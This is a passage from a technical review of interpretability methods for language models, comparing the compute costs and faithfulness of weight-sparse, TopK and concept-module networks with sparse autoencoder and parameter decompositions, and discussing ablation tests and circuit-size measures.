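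The alternative is to skip the zeros and process the remaining weights on the slower circuits. Those are about 16 times slower, so skipping should be faster overall once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that it was faster only below 1%. They also tried putting two zeros in every group of four weights, which in theory doubles the speed of the tensor cores, but the gain was generally smaller.

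Skipping zeros helps training less than inference because the gradient for the weights is a product of two dense matrices, the optimizer keeps running averages for every weight, and the network reaches its final sparsity only partway through training. Special hardware would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that it could never match dense hardware, because connecting any weight to any arithmetic unit takes space on the chip.

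A compute estimate depends on which operations it counts. If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, counting just the multiplications by nonzero weights can give an estimate 1,000 times lower than counting every multiplication the GPU performs. Hardware time is harder to compare between machines, but it better reflects what a developer pays.

### TopK language models

TopK language models keep their weights dense, so they suit GPUs much better. Their cost is mainly in loss. The report of a 0.22-nat gap in the largest model by Takahashi and colleagues is part of a pattern across their six pairs of models, all trained on about 20 billion tokens. Taking the logarithm of each perplexity ratio gives these gaps:

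| Layers | Gap with 1,024 channels (nats) | Gap with 2,048 channels (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 24 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The gap more than doubles with depth and hardly depends on width. This may be because each additional TopK layer has to pass its information through 64 active channels. An estimate of the gap from the shallow models alone would have been much too low for the deep ones.

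Comparing models directly gives a rough multiplier without a fitted curve, which avoids the uncertainty about E and α. The TopK model with 24 layers and 2,048 channels has a validation perplexity of 11.63, while a dense model of the same width with only 8 layers reaches 11.22. If compute is proportional to depth, the multiplier is at least 3. The narrower models give the same result, with perplexities of 14.96 for the 24-layer TopK model and 14.67 for the 8-layer dense one. A dense model of a different shape might do better still, which would raise the multiplier.

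The benchmark results need careful reading because several of the dense models were barely better than guessing. The largest TopK model scores close to its dense counterpart on WinoGrande (52.3% against 53.2%) and higher on OpenBookQA (27.8% against 25.4%), but guessing gives 50% and 25% on these, so the dense model had almost no ability to begin with. On HellaSwag, where guessing also gives 25%, the dense model scores 37.5% and the TopK model 27.9%, so most of the ability above chance is gone. The result is more encouraging on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, where accuracy falls only from 38.8% to 35.1%.

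The gap is also larger on unfamiliar text. On WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, perplexity rises from 11.73 to 21.98, which is a loss increase of 0.63 nats. That is almost three times the gap on text like the training data, so a multiplier based on the validation loss alone understates the drop in performance.

### Models with a concept module

Guide Labs, a company that sells interpretable models, reports the smallest penalty. Its Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, trained to fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens, and each position can use information from its whole block and all earlier blocks.

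Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the company made it interpretable. A concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output layer, and splits the final hidden state h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 known, named concepts, and u is a similar sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model forms itself. The residual ε is whatever is left. The output layer is linear, so the score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and ε. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unnamed concepts are active at each position.

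This is a much milder constraint than weight sparsity. The layers below the concept module form an ordinary dense transformer, so the module can show which concepts contribute to an output but not how the earlier layers computed them. Information can also bypass the concepts through ε, although by Guide Labs' own measure the concepts account for about 88% of the size of the output scores. An earlier design in Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, fed only k + u to the output layer. When Madsen and colleagues removed ε from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its performance dropped sharply, so they kept ε. The small performance loss from this constraint therefore depends partly on letting information bypass the concepts.

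The module also takes up a smaller share of the parameters as the model grows, falling from about 89% in a model with a 10-million-parameter transformer to 4% in Steerling-8B. With a fixed concept library, the module grows in proportion to the width d, while the transformer grows in proportion to d² times the number of layers. The share would fall more slowly if a more capable model needed a larger library.

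To measure how much the concept module reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the module. All the runs used the same data, optimizer and learning-rate schedule. For each type, they trained four to six model sizes at each of four compute budgets, then fitted the best loss against compute. They included the module's own operations in the compute of the models that had it. This is a good design because the module is the main difference within each pair.

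Guide Labs' announcement, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), describes models with the concept module as having the same scaling slope as models without it, with "a small constant gap" in loss. The fits in the technical report instead express the difference as a change in the exponents, not as a number of nats. For next-token models, the loss exponent goes from −0.060 without the module to −0.070 with it, and for diffusion models from −0.053 to −0.072. In both cases, loss falls faster with compute when the module is included, so the gap narrows.

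Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper slopes in the next-token fits to the smallest concept models, in which the fixed library takes up most of the parameters and raises the loss. They don't conclude that the multiplier falls by a factor of about 1.5 with each tenfold increase in compute until the concept module eventually improves the model, although the fits, taken literally, imply this. The runs are therefore good evidence that the penalty doesn't grow within the tested range, but much weaker evidence of its size in a large model. The listed budgets run from 6 × 10^18 to about 3 × 10^20 operations, a factor of about 50, which is narrower than the three orders of magnitude the company cites.

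When loss is converted to compute, E and α have to come from the same fit. The exponents above come from a curve without the irreducible loss E. Madsen and colleagues separately fitted a curve that includes E, and estimated it at 1.857 for the ordinary next-token models. Putting 1.857 and the exponent 0.060 into the multiplier formula for losses of 3.0 and 3.1 gives 4.0, whereas the curve that the exponent came from gives (3.1/3.0)^(1/0.060), or 1.7.

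A diffusion model's loss is an upper bound on its average surprisal, and the estimate depends on how many tokens the researchers mask. Four estimation methods applied to the same models gave irreducible losses from 1.9 to 3.4 nats. Researchers can compare two diffusion models using the same method, but the difference between a diffusion model's loss and a next-token model's loss would be meaningless.

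The fits for small concept models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. This is a respectable forecast over a 250-fold increase in compute, but the error is about as large as the gap in the worked example, which was equivalent to between 1.6 and 4.4 times the compute. We therefore can't tell from it how much the module raises the loss at this scale. Measuring that would require an 8-billion-parameter model trained in the same way without the module.

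Guide Labs instead compares Steerling-8B with other companies' models on seven benchmarks. The table gives the average score and the scores on two of the seven, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GSM8K (school math problems).

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
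| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B's average is about 6 points, or 11%, below the mean of the other six models, which roughly fits the company's description of "within ∼10%". It is well behind LLaDA, which is also a diffusion model and used about twice the compute. Its average is higher than those of LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K. Without that benchmark, Steerling-8B averages 52.9, LLaMA2 54.0 and DeepSeek 54.6.

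The GSM8K score depends heavily on the training data. Before a final training stage of 150 billion tokens with added math and code, Steerling-8B scored 14.0%, about the same as LLaMA2 and DeepSeek. Its weak results in some other subjects may also have little to do with the concept module. Madsen and colleagues traced a decline in MMLU during pretraining to a schedule that masked too many tokens. Because the models in the table differ in data, training schedule and architecture, one can't derive a compute multiplier from it. The paired runs are much better evidence of the concept module's effect.

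### Total and marginal accounting

The compute figures so far include pretraining for the designed networks but not for the models that SAEs describe. Whether an SAE's figure should include its model's pretraining depends on the decision someone is making. Let D be the compute to pretrain a dense model, m·D the compute to train an equally good constrained model, and R the compute to decompose the dense one.

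Someone who has no model yet has to pay for everything, so total accounting compares

m·D with D + R.

Someone who already has the dense model pays only for what comes next, so marginal accounting compares

m·D with R.

The ranking reverses between the two whenever m·D lies between R and D + R. Writing r for R/D, this happens when

m − 1 < r < m.

With a multiplier of 100, the rules give different results only if the decomposition takes at least 99 times as much compute as pretraining. Weight-sparse training therefore takes more compute than almost any recovered decomposition, whichever rule one uses. With a multiplier close to 1, the choice of rule can determine which method takes less compute.

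Consider an illustrative dense model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 channels, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter and token, or 6.5 × 10^22 in all. Suppose researchers fit an SAE with 131,072 features to every layer and train each on 40 billion tokens. The SAEs have about 34 billion parameters between them, so fitting them takes about 8.2 × 10^21 operations. Running the dense model to collect the activations adds a little under a tenth of that. The decomposition costs about 14% of pretraining. Now suppose that a designed alternative has a multiplier of 1.1:

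| Situation | Designed (dense pretraining = 1) | Recovered (dense pretraining = 1) | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model exists yet | 1.10 | 1.14 | Designed |
| The dense model already exists | 1.10 | 0.14 | Recovered |

The first result depends on how much data the SAEs are trained on. Those in *Weights Read and Write Features* used less, 500 million tokens each. With that budget, the illustrative decomposition would take about 0.2% of the compute used for pretraining and come out ahead under both rules, though probably with a larger replacement error. The compute for a recovered decomposition should therefore be reported with its replacement error, just as the compute for a designed network should be reported with its loss.

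Published comparisons don't always state which rule they follow. When Yan and colleagues report that their factorization of GPT-2 needed under 1% of the tokens used for weight-sparse pretraining, they leave out GPT-2's own pretraining. That rule suits a researcher who wants to study GPT-2, but not a developer choosing how to build a new model. Training a separate designed network doesn't answer a question about an existing model, however much compute is used. Training a bridged sparse model might, but all of the compute it takes is in addition to the compute used to train the dense model.

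### Costs that depend on use

One-off costs matter less the more often people use the result:

cost per use = one-off cost / number of uses + cost of each use.

A published SAE for a popular open model can serve hundreds of projects, so the compute used to train it is negligible per project. A decomposition of a private model that its developer replaces after a few months has only that long to justify the compute spent on it. Studying how a network develops takes especially large amounts of compute when the parts are recovered after training, since each saved snapshot may need its own decomposition. If each decomposition takes 14% of the pretraining compute, decomposing eight snapshots would take more compute than pretraining the model. Every snapshot of a TopK language model already contains the parts, so Takahashi and colleagues could follow individual neurons through training without any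 extra fitting.

Designed networks can also require one-off work outside training. Before training Steerling-8B, Guide Labs had to build a concept library and label about 1.2 trillion tokens, in 11 billion chunks, with the concepts they contain. The formula that Madsen and colleagues use for training compute covers only the model, so this work has to be counted separately. A later model could reuse the labels if it trains on the same text.

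A weight-sparse transformer uses 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for every token as a comparable dense model, whether or not anyone looks at its circuits. A dense model needs extra compute only when someone wants an explanation, but monitoring every output shrinks that advantage. In the illustrative 8-billion-parameter model, the encoder of a single SAE adds about 7% to the compute for each token. Running the encoders for all 32 layers adds more than 200%, because together they have twice as many parameters as the model. Steerling-8B's concept module adds about 4%, but it describes only the final hidden state, so it should be compared with the single SAE.

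The analysis also takes compute and labor. Gao and colleagues needed 5,120 pruning runs per model to cover all their tasks, then spent about a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand. The work grows with the number of behaviors studied, and recovered circuits require it too if researchers search for them as thoroughly.

Explaining every part in advance costs more as the number of parts grows. At an illustrative price of a tenth of a cent per explanation, the 442,368 components of the GPT-2 decomposition would cost about $440 and the 16 million features of the GPT-4 SAE about $16,000. Checking the explanations can cost much more than writing them, because a language model has to predict each feature's activity on many pieces of text. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found GPT-4 too expensive for testing whether explanations were overly broad, so they used a cheaper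 method based on short token patterns. Steerling-8B's known concepts come with names, but its 101,196 unnamed ones would have to be explained and checked like SAE features.

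## Testing whether a decomposition is faithful

Faithfulness is the degree to which a description matches what the network computes, beyond giving the same answers. A decomposition can be small and readable and take little compute, yet still misdescribe the network. Suppose a language model must continue "when Mia was at the store, Leo urged" with "him" or "her", and the pronoun should refer to the first person. One possible circuit looks up the gender of the first name, while another looks up the gender of the second name and picks the opposite pronoun. If every test prompt names one man and one woman, both circuits always give the right answer, so we can't tell from their accuracy which one the model uses.

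### Measuring the difference in output

Most tests alter the network according to the description and check how much its output changes. The replacement error measures this change as a rise in cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the true next token. Suppose the network gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the altered network gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first is the true next token, the replacement error is zero even though the predictions differ.

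The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x)),

where p(x) is the original network's probability for token x and q(x) is the altered network's. In the example it is 0.42 nats. It equals the replacement error one would expect on text that the original network had written itself. KL divergence is therefore the better measure of faithfulness, since a faithful description should also reproduce the network's mistakes.

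Many papers instead report the share of the loss recovered, on which the GPT-4 SAE scored 98.2%. If the original CE is 3.2 nats, ablating a layer raises it to 12, and replacing the layer with a decomposition gives 3.5, the score is (12 − 3.5)/(12 − 3.2), or 97%. Despite this high score, the replacement adds 0.3 nats, which raises perplexity by 35%. If ablation had raised CE only to 5, the same replacement would have scored 83%. A network whose CE rises more under ablation thus gets a higher score for the same error. Designed and ordinary networks may differ in how much ablation raises their CE, so a comparison between them should report the error in nats.

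A test needs many inputs, whatever measure it uses. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit can match the full model on one input while computing a very different function, just as two different curves can cross at a point. Adding more of the model's connections to the circuit can even worsen the match on that input while bringing the circuit closer to the model overall.

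### Sufficiency and necessity

For a circuit C, two quantities describe how much the behavior depends on it:

sufficiency gap = CE_task(everything outside C ablated) − CE_task(full network)

necessity gap = CE_task(only C ablated) − CE_task(full network).

C is sufficient if the sufficiency gap is close to zero, and necessary if the necessity gap is large. Gao and colleagues report that their sparse circuits are both. The model can still perform the tasks when every node outside the circuit is frozen at its average activation, and ablating the few nodes in the circuit severely impairs its performance.

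The sufficiency result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pruning method searches for circuits that do the task with everything else ablated. Necessity is a more independent check, but it is easy to pass. Removing one essential connection can make the network fail the task, so a circuit with that connection and dozens of irrelevant ones would count as necessary.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also compares its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. All 75 ranked above the random sets. This test is easy to pass, since a small random set of connections will rarely form a working path from input to output.

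Redundancy causes a different problem because it lets more than one circuit pass an ablation test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example, in which a network copies its input X, either 0 or 1, to two nodes A and B and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. If either node is ablated to zero, the other still gives the right output. The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B are the same size, so choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. Setting a node's value by hand shows what each circuit leaves out. If X is 0 and B is forced to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only A outputs 0. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the network under every such intervention.

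In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in GPT-2. The task was to pick which of two named people is the indirect object of a sentence. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, yet both were right every time. Removing either one left accuracy at about 46%, roughly the level of guessing.

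Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can have many valid mechanisms for one task, but their result may partly reflect a search that can assemble working circuits the model doesn't normally use. Removing the first circuit makes the model fail, even though 93% of the second circuit's connections remain. Either the 96 connections the two circuits share are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is inactive. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal hurt performance on the task, so neither sufficiency nor necessity was an independent test.

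### Why designed networks need the same tests

The zero replacement error of a weight-sparse transformer doesn't extend to its circuits. A circuit is a claim about which parts of the network matter for one behavior, and this claim can be false even if every weight in the circuit is the network's own. When pruning freezes most of a node's inputs, the node may compute an activation that never occurs in the full network and pass it on to later nodes.

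Pruning also chooses from a huge number of possible circuits. In a network with 10,000 nodes, for example, there are about 4 × 10^87 ways to pick 30, so the choice carries about 290 bits of information. Listing the gender of ten names takes only 10 bits, so the choice of nodes could supply much of the answer. Drori cites earlier work on images in which masking selected parts of a network with random weights was enough to get good performance, although the whole network couldn't do the task.

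### Drori's tests of pruned circuits

Drori trained weight-sparse transformers on simple stories and pruned them on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" after a name, the two-person task described above, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a period. The names were five common male names and five common female names. The mixed result on circuit size came from the question task, where only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the reduction was smaller than on the pronoun tasks.

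The circuits also looked readable. In one circuit for the two-person task, an attention output lowers the score of "him" when the first name is female. Drori then checked whether such circuits matched the full models.

One check used a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, so it typically gave the right word a probability above 95%. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring. But the model had no reason to learn the nonsense task, so a small circuit with a low loss isn't evidence that the full model does the task.

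Pruning could also remove a step that the model relies on. In the full model, one attention head attends from the last token back to the name. The pronoun circuit includes this head but none of the nodes that control where it attends, so in the circuit the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the value nodes it keeps respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. An explanation based on this circuit would leave out how the full model finds the name.

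Some nodes had different roles before and after pruning. One was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the original. Another detected questions in the pruned model, but in the original its activation at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question. Labels based on these nodes' activations in the pruned model would therefore be wrong for the original.

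The clearest failure was on new inputs. Drori pruned the two-person task only on prompts that named one man and one woman, then tested prompts with two men or two women. The full model was right on 89% of the mixed prompts and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it must have relied mainly on the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with the same settings but different starting masks and data orders. In 77 runs, the circuit reached a loss below 0.15, the target Gao and colleagues used. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, as expected if they used the second name and chose the opposite gender. The explanation a researcher found would therefore have depended on chance.

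Part of the problem may come from normalization. Before the output layer, the model divides its activations x by their typical size,

rms(x) = √((1/n) Σ x_i²).

Suppose a circuit contributes 0.5 toward the right answer. If the typical activation size in the full model is 10, normalization reduces the contribution to 0.05. If pruning shrinks the typical size to 1, the contribution remains 0.5 after normalization. A few nodes with a minor role in the full model can then determine the pruned model's answer.

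Drori prevented this by saving the divisors from the full model and using them in the pruned one. The circuits became much larger at any given loss. They generalized better to same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 residual channels, but worse in the model with 1,024. Drori tuned the pruning settings only once for each model and task before running the 100 seeds, so chance in the tuning could explain this difference. Freezing the divisors removes one source of unfaithfulness but doesn't make the circuits reliably faithful.

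Drori also ranked nodes by how much the loss rose when each was ablated in the full model. The circuits contained few of the 20 highest-ranked nodes. This may not be a serious failure, because many of the missing nodes were active on nearly every input and may only keep other activations in their usual range.

These findings count against the pruning method, but Drori explicitly says they provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. They also don't show that the circuits in the original study are unfaithful. Drori set ablated nodes to zero because this usually gave much smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori suspects that using averages would have been more faithful, but even the simple pronoun task then needed about 100 nodes.

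At least one of the original circuits also correctly predicted errors in the full model. This circuit determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should therefore make the model close a flat list with two brackets, and a very long nested list should dilute the signal and make the model close it with one. Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions in the full model. This is much stronger evidence than a low task loss, because the circuit predicted errors that the pruning data didn't contain. But it covers only one circuit, which they had simplified by hand.

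### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

The value that replaces an ablated activation affects what a test can detect. Researchers can replace the activation with zero, its mean, or its value on another randomly chosen input, which is called resampling ablation. With resampling, the part's activation is still typical but carries no information about the current input.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal for testing explanations, argues for resampling activations rather than replacing them with zeros or averages. A part is usually called irrelevant when the task doesn't depend on the information in it, but removing such a part can still break the network. Zeros and averages can also be values that the network never produces. For example, if a pair of activations always lies on a circle, their average can be at the center, and training didn't determine how later layers should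 respond to that value.

Gao and colleagues accept that mean ablation is the weaker test, but they argue that unfamiliar activations should harm performance much more often than they help. Mean ablation would then tend to make circuits look too large, not too small. This is plausible for randomly chosen nodes, but pruning selects the sets of nodes for which ablation does the least harm, so it can find the rare cases in which unfamiliar activations help. Drori's smaller circuits under zero ablation are consistent with this.

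Replacing activations with those from a closely matched prompt has a different weakness, which is that it preserves whatever the two prompts share. In the task of telling a set from a string, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Swapping activations leaves the name intact, so the test can't detect that a circuit lacks the step that copies it. Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get good scores this way, but the circuits were unsatisfying. Mean ablation over the pretraining data removes the name, which shows that the step is missing.

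### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing extends resampling to the parts inside an explanation. A researcher first states what each important part represents. The method then swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies the swap shouldn't matter.

Suppose a network receives three numbers, and the explanation is that node A checks whether the first exceeds 3, node B checks whether the second exceeds 3, and node D outputs "true" if either check succeeds. On the input (5, 6, 7), the method can replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 both exceed 3. It can replace the activation of an irrelevant node C with one from any input. It can also change the second and third numbers on the path into A, because only the first should matter there. The method works back from the output to the input and makes all these replacements in the same run. If the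 explanation is right, the network's performance should hardly change.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. An explanation scores 100% if the model's loss after the swaps equals the intact model's loss, and 0% if it equals the loss when the labels are shuffled. Two partial explanations scored 88% and 84%, and combining them gave 72%. The combined explanation permits more swaps, with activations from up to 51 inputs in one run, so errors can show up in more places.

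The second test concerned induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in the text predicts "B" after the next "A". A standard explanation of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35% of the performance. When the researchers revised it to let the attention pattern depend on three consecutive tokens and to include several other paths, it recovered 86%. The standard explanation described a real mechanism but left out much of what the model was doing.

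Passing the test doesn't prove that an explanation is right. If two properties always occur together in the data, the method can't distinguish a node that detects one from a node that detects the other. An explanation can also pass while omitting parts that suppress an answer. If those parts only reduce performance on the chosen inputs, scrambling them improves performance and can offset errors elsewhere. The method also handles continuous quantities poorly, because it swaps activations only between inputs with exactly equal values.

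The sparse circuits of Gao and colleagues don't fully pass causal scrubbing. Nodes with the same supposed meaning aren't always interchangeable, and even resampling only the irrelevant nodes is a much harder test than mean ablation. One of the researchers behind causal scrubbing later wrote that the method had seen little use, partly because it makes explanations look bad, and doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. If so, a comparison has to measure how far each decomposition falls short under the same test, not just whether it passes.

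### Random and adversarial ablation

A test that switches off all the supposedly irrelevant parts at once can miss errors that cancel. Suppose one part adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both look irrelevant, but removing either one alone changes the score by 5. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced an early form of parameter decomposition, therefore counted parts as inactive only if every combination of them could be removed without changing the output.

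Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, turned this requirement into a training method. A small network estimates the importance g_c of each component c on the current input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the component by

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c,

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with importance 1 always stays fully on, while one with importance 0 can take any strength. Training keeps the output close to the original under these random settings, and a separate penalty pushes the importances toward zero. A cancelling pair can't pass as irrelevant for long, because the two strengths will usually differ.

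The stricter requirement also rules out a decomposition that merely memorizes answers. Such a decomposition could have one component for each training example, built to give the right output on that example and switched off on all others. It would reproduce every training output without describing the network. But if the components for two examples were turned on together, each would interfere with the other's answer. In a faithful decomposition, the components needed for two examples should together still give the right output on both, so that explanations of single inputs can add up to an explanation of the whole network.

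Random settings mostly measure average behavior and may miss rare combinations that do great damage. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversary, an optimizer that adjusts the r_c to make the output as wrong as possible. They decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active components, of which about 205 mattered at a typical token. The loss depended heavily on which components were on:

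| Components left on | Validation CE |
|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 |
| All components | 2.72 |
| Important ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The replacement error of this single decomposition therefore ranges from 0.01 to 0.31 nats. The lowest figure shows only that the components add up to roughly the original weights. It doesn't test whether the method identified the right components for each input.

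The adversary did far more damage. The KL divergence from the original network was 0.83 nats after 20 optimization steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320, even though the adversary could weaken only components that the method had rated less than fully important. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is less robust than they would like.

Requiring complete robustness would be too strict, however. Under superposition, many inactive mechanisms each add a little interference, and these contributions largely cancel. If 10,000 contributions are each +0.001 or −0.001 at random, their total typically has a magnitude of around 0.1. An adversary that removes all the contributions that happen to be negative on one input leaves a total of about 5. This could break a decomposition that most researchers would accept.

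Bushnaq and colleagues restrict the adversary by making it use the same settings for every sequence in a batch. The interference differs between inputs, so the same settings can't exploit it on every input, whereas a real flaw in the decomposition tends to affect many inputs. How much robustness to require is still an open question, but Bushnaq and colleagues suggest judging it by the ablations people would realistically make when studying or editing the model. Plotting the error against the number of adversarial steps for both decompositions would be a more informative comparison than choosing one cutoff.

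The same idea can be applied to a circuit from a designed network. Instead of freezing every node outside the circuit at its mean, a researcher would set each to

r_i · x_i + (1 − r_i) · mean_i,

with r_i chosen at random or by an adversary. If every r_i is 1, the full network runs unchanged. Drori's nonsense circuit would fail at once, because the full network doesn't continue a story with "is" after male names. The normalization loophole would also shrink, since the activations would often stay close to their usual size.

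### Testing both kinds of decomposition alike

A fair test has to apply the same ablation rule to the designed network and the recovered decomposition, including the same replacement values, treatment of normalization and number of adversarial steps. A recovered decomposition also has a leftover, the part of the activations or weights that it doesn't reproduce. If the leftover stays on, it can carry computation that the circuit omits, which would favor the recovered decomposition because a designed network has no leftover. Bushnaq and colleagues treat the leftover as unimportant on every input and let the adversary vary it too.

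*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) looks for hidden duplicates in the leftover or the inactive components by comparing the effect of ablating a component in the circuit alone with the effect in the full model. If the damage is much greater in the circuit alone, something outside the circuit probably does the same job. A decomposition for code that uses the Python libraries numpy and pandas appeared complete, but one for CSS, the styling language of web pages, showed preliminary signs of having missed some duplicates. The same check would work on a pruned circuit from a weight-sparse transformer.

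Designed networks and decompositions should both also be tested under ablation rules they weren't trained with. Bushnaq and colleagues note that training directly for reconstruction with only the important components on could make it almost perfect without capturing any more of the model's computation. In their main comparison, parameter decomposition had a better trade-off between sparsity and loss than transcoders. It no longer had a clear lead when they matched the training objectives, although the transcoders did worse under objectives they hadn't been trained on. Testing a designed network under a rule other than mean ablation would show whether its circuits are similarly fitted to mean ablation.

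Held-out inputs should break patterns in the prompts used to find the circuit, as the same-gender prompts do. More prompts of the original kind wouldn't have exposed Drori's bad circuits. The test should then compare each circuit's output on the held-out inputs with that of the full network it is meant to explain. For a recovered decomposition, the full network is the original dense model, not a version with the decomposition already in place. KL divergence suits this comparison because it also penalizes a circuit for giving the right answer when the full network gives a wrong one.

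Running the search on a nonsense task shows how easily it can produce a circuit for something the network doesn't do. The search effort needs to be the same for networks trained in parts and networks decomposed after training, since more attempts give more chances to find an accidental solution. A large dictionary may also make nonsense circuits easier to find because it offers more possible combinations. A choice of 30 features from a dictionary of a million takes about 490 bits to specify, compared with 290 for 30 nodes from 10,000. Reporting the sizes of the real and nonsense circuits together would reveal this effect. In Drori's sparse model, the ratio of real to nonsense circuit size was about 1 to 3, but there is no corresponding figure for the dense model.

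That missing figure affects how to interpret the 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models. If shortcuts in pruning shrink the sparse circuits more than the dense ones, a faithful method would give a smaller difference, and if they shrink the dense circuits more, it would give a larger one. Drori proposes repeating the measurement once a pruning method passes a good test of faithfulness.

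## Counting parts and connections

Gao and colleagues counted edges when they found a 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models. Drori counted nodes, and papers on SAEs and transcoders often report only the number of features active at a token. People describe all three counts as measures of sparsity, but a decomposition can look sparse on one and dense on another.

### Active parts, nonzero weights, nodes and edges

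The number of parts active at a token is ‖z‖₀, the number of nonzero entries in the list of activations z. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) includes SAEs for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model, with 64 of 262,144 features active at each token. The researchers chose 64 in advance, so it isn't a finding about Gemma. Weight-sparse transformers don't look especially sparse by this count, because Gao and colleagues let a quarter of the entries be nonzero, which means a layer can read from 512 of 2,048 residual channels.

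The size of the dictionary doesn't show how many parts the network has either. Two of the Gemma SAEs differed only in their random starting point, and 4.8% of the features in one had a close match in the other. Among features that resembled a single neuron, 83% had a close match, compared with 1.2% of the rest. These neuron-like features made up 4.4% of the dictionary but accounted for 19% of its activity.

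The number of nonzero weights, ‖W‖₀, describes the whole network and doesn't depend on the input. A network designed to have few active parts can still have many nonzero weights, because each part can have many connections. In the constrained model of Korznikov and colleagues, the output of an MLP at each token is a sum of eight vectors, one per active neuron, but the vectors are dense.

Nodes and edges describe the circuit for one behavior. Yan and colleagues define both counts for a set S of selected units:

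C_unit(S) = |S|

C_edge(S) = Σ_{i∈S} (‖r_i‖₀ + ‖w_i‖₀),

where r_i contains the weights through which unit i reads and w_i those through which it writes. The edge count leaves out units that have no connection on one of the two sides.

Counts per token and counts per circuit cover different amounts of text. Gao and colleagues use the same circuit for every prompt in a task. An SAE with 64 features active on each token could use anywhere from 64 to 6,400 different features over 100 tokens, so a fair comparison needs to count the different features used across all the prompts.

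### Why units and edges disagree

Suppose a circuit in GPT-2 Small, which has 768 residual channels, consists of ten transcoder features that each read from and write to all of those channels. Suppose another circuit consists of ten weight-sparse neurons with eight connections each.

| Circuit | Units | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Ten transcoder features | 10 | 10 × (768 + 768) = 15,360 |
| Ten weight-sparse neurons | 10 | 10 × 8 = 80 |

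The two circuits have the same number of units, but one has 192 times as many edges. The unit count leaves out the 1,536 numbers needed to specify what a transcoder feature reads and writes. Yan and colleagues make the same objection to methods that split a matrix into components with dense vectors, because a few such components don't necessarily form a compact circuit. In the extreme case, an entire MLP would count as one unit.

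The edge count has the opposite bias. It favors weight-sparse parts by construction because it depends on the choice of coordinates. The vector (1, 0) has one nonzero entry, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which has two. Apart from some details of normalization, one can rotate the residual stream of an ordinary transformer and adjust the weights to match without changing any output. Its individual channels therefore have no special status, and the 768 numbers through which a feature reads specify a single direction. Someone who knows what that direction means doesn't have to interpret each number separately. Weight-sparse training makes the individual channels matter, and parts that use few of them get a lower edge count.

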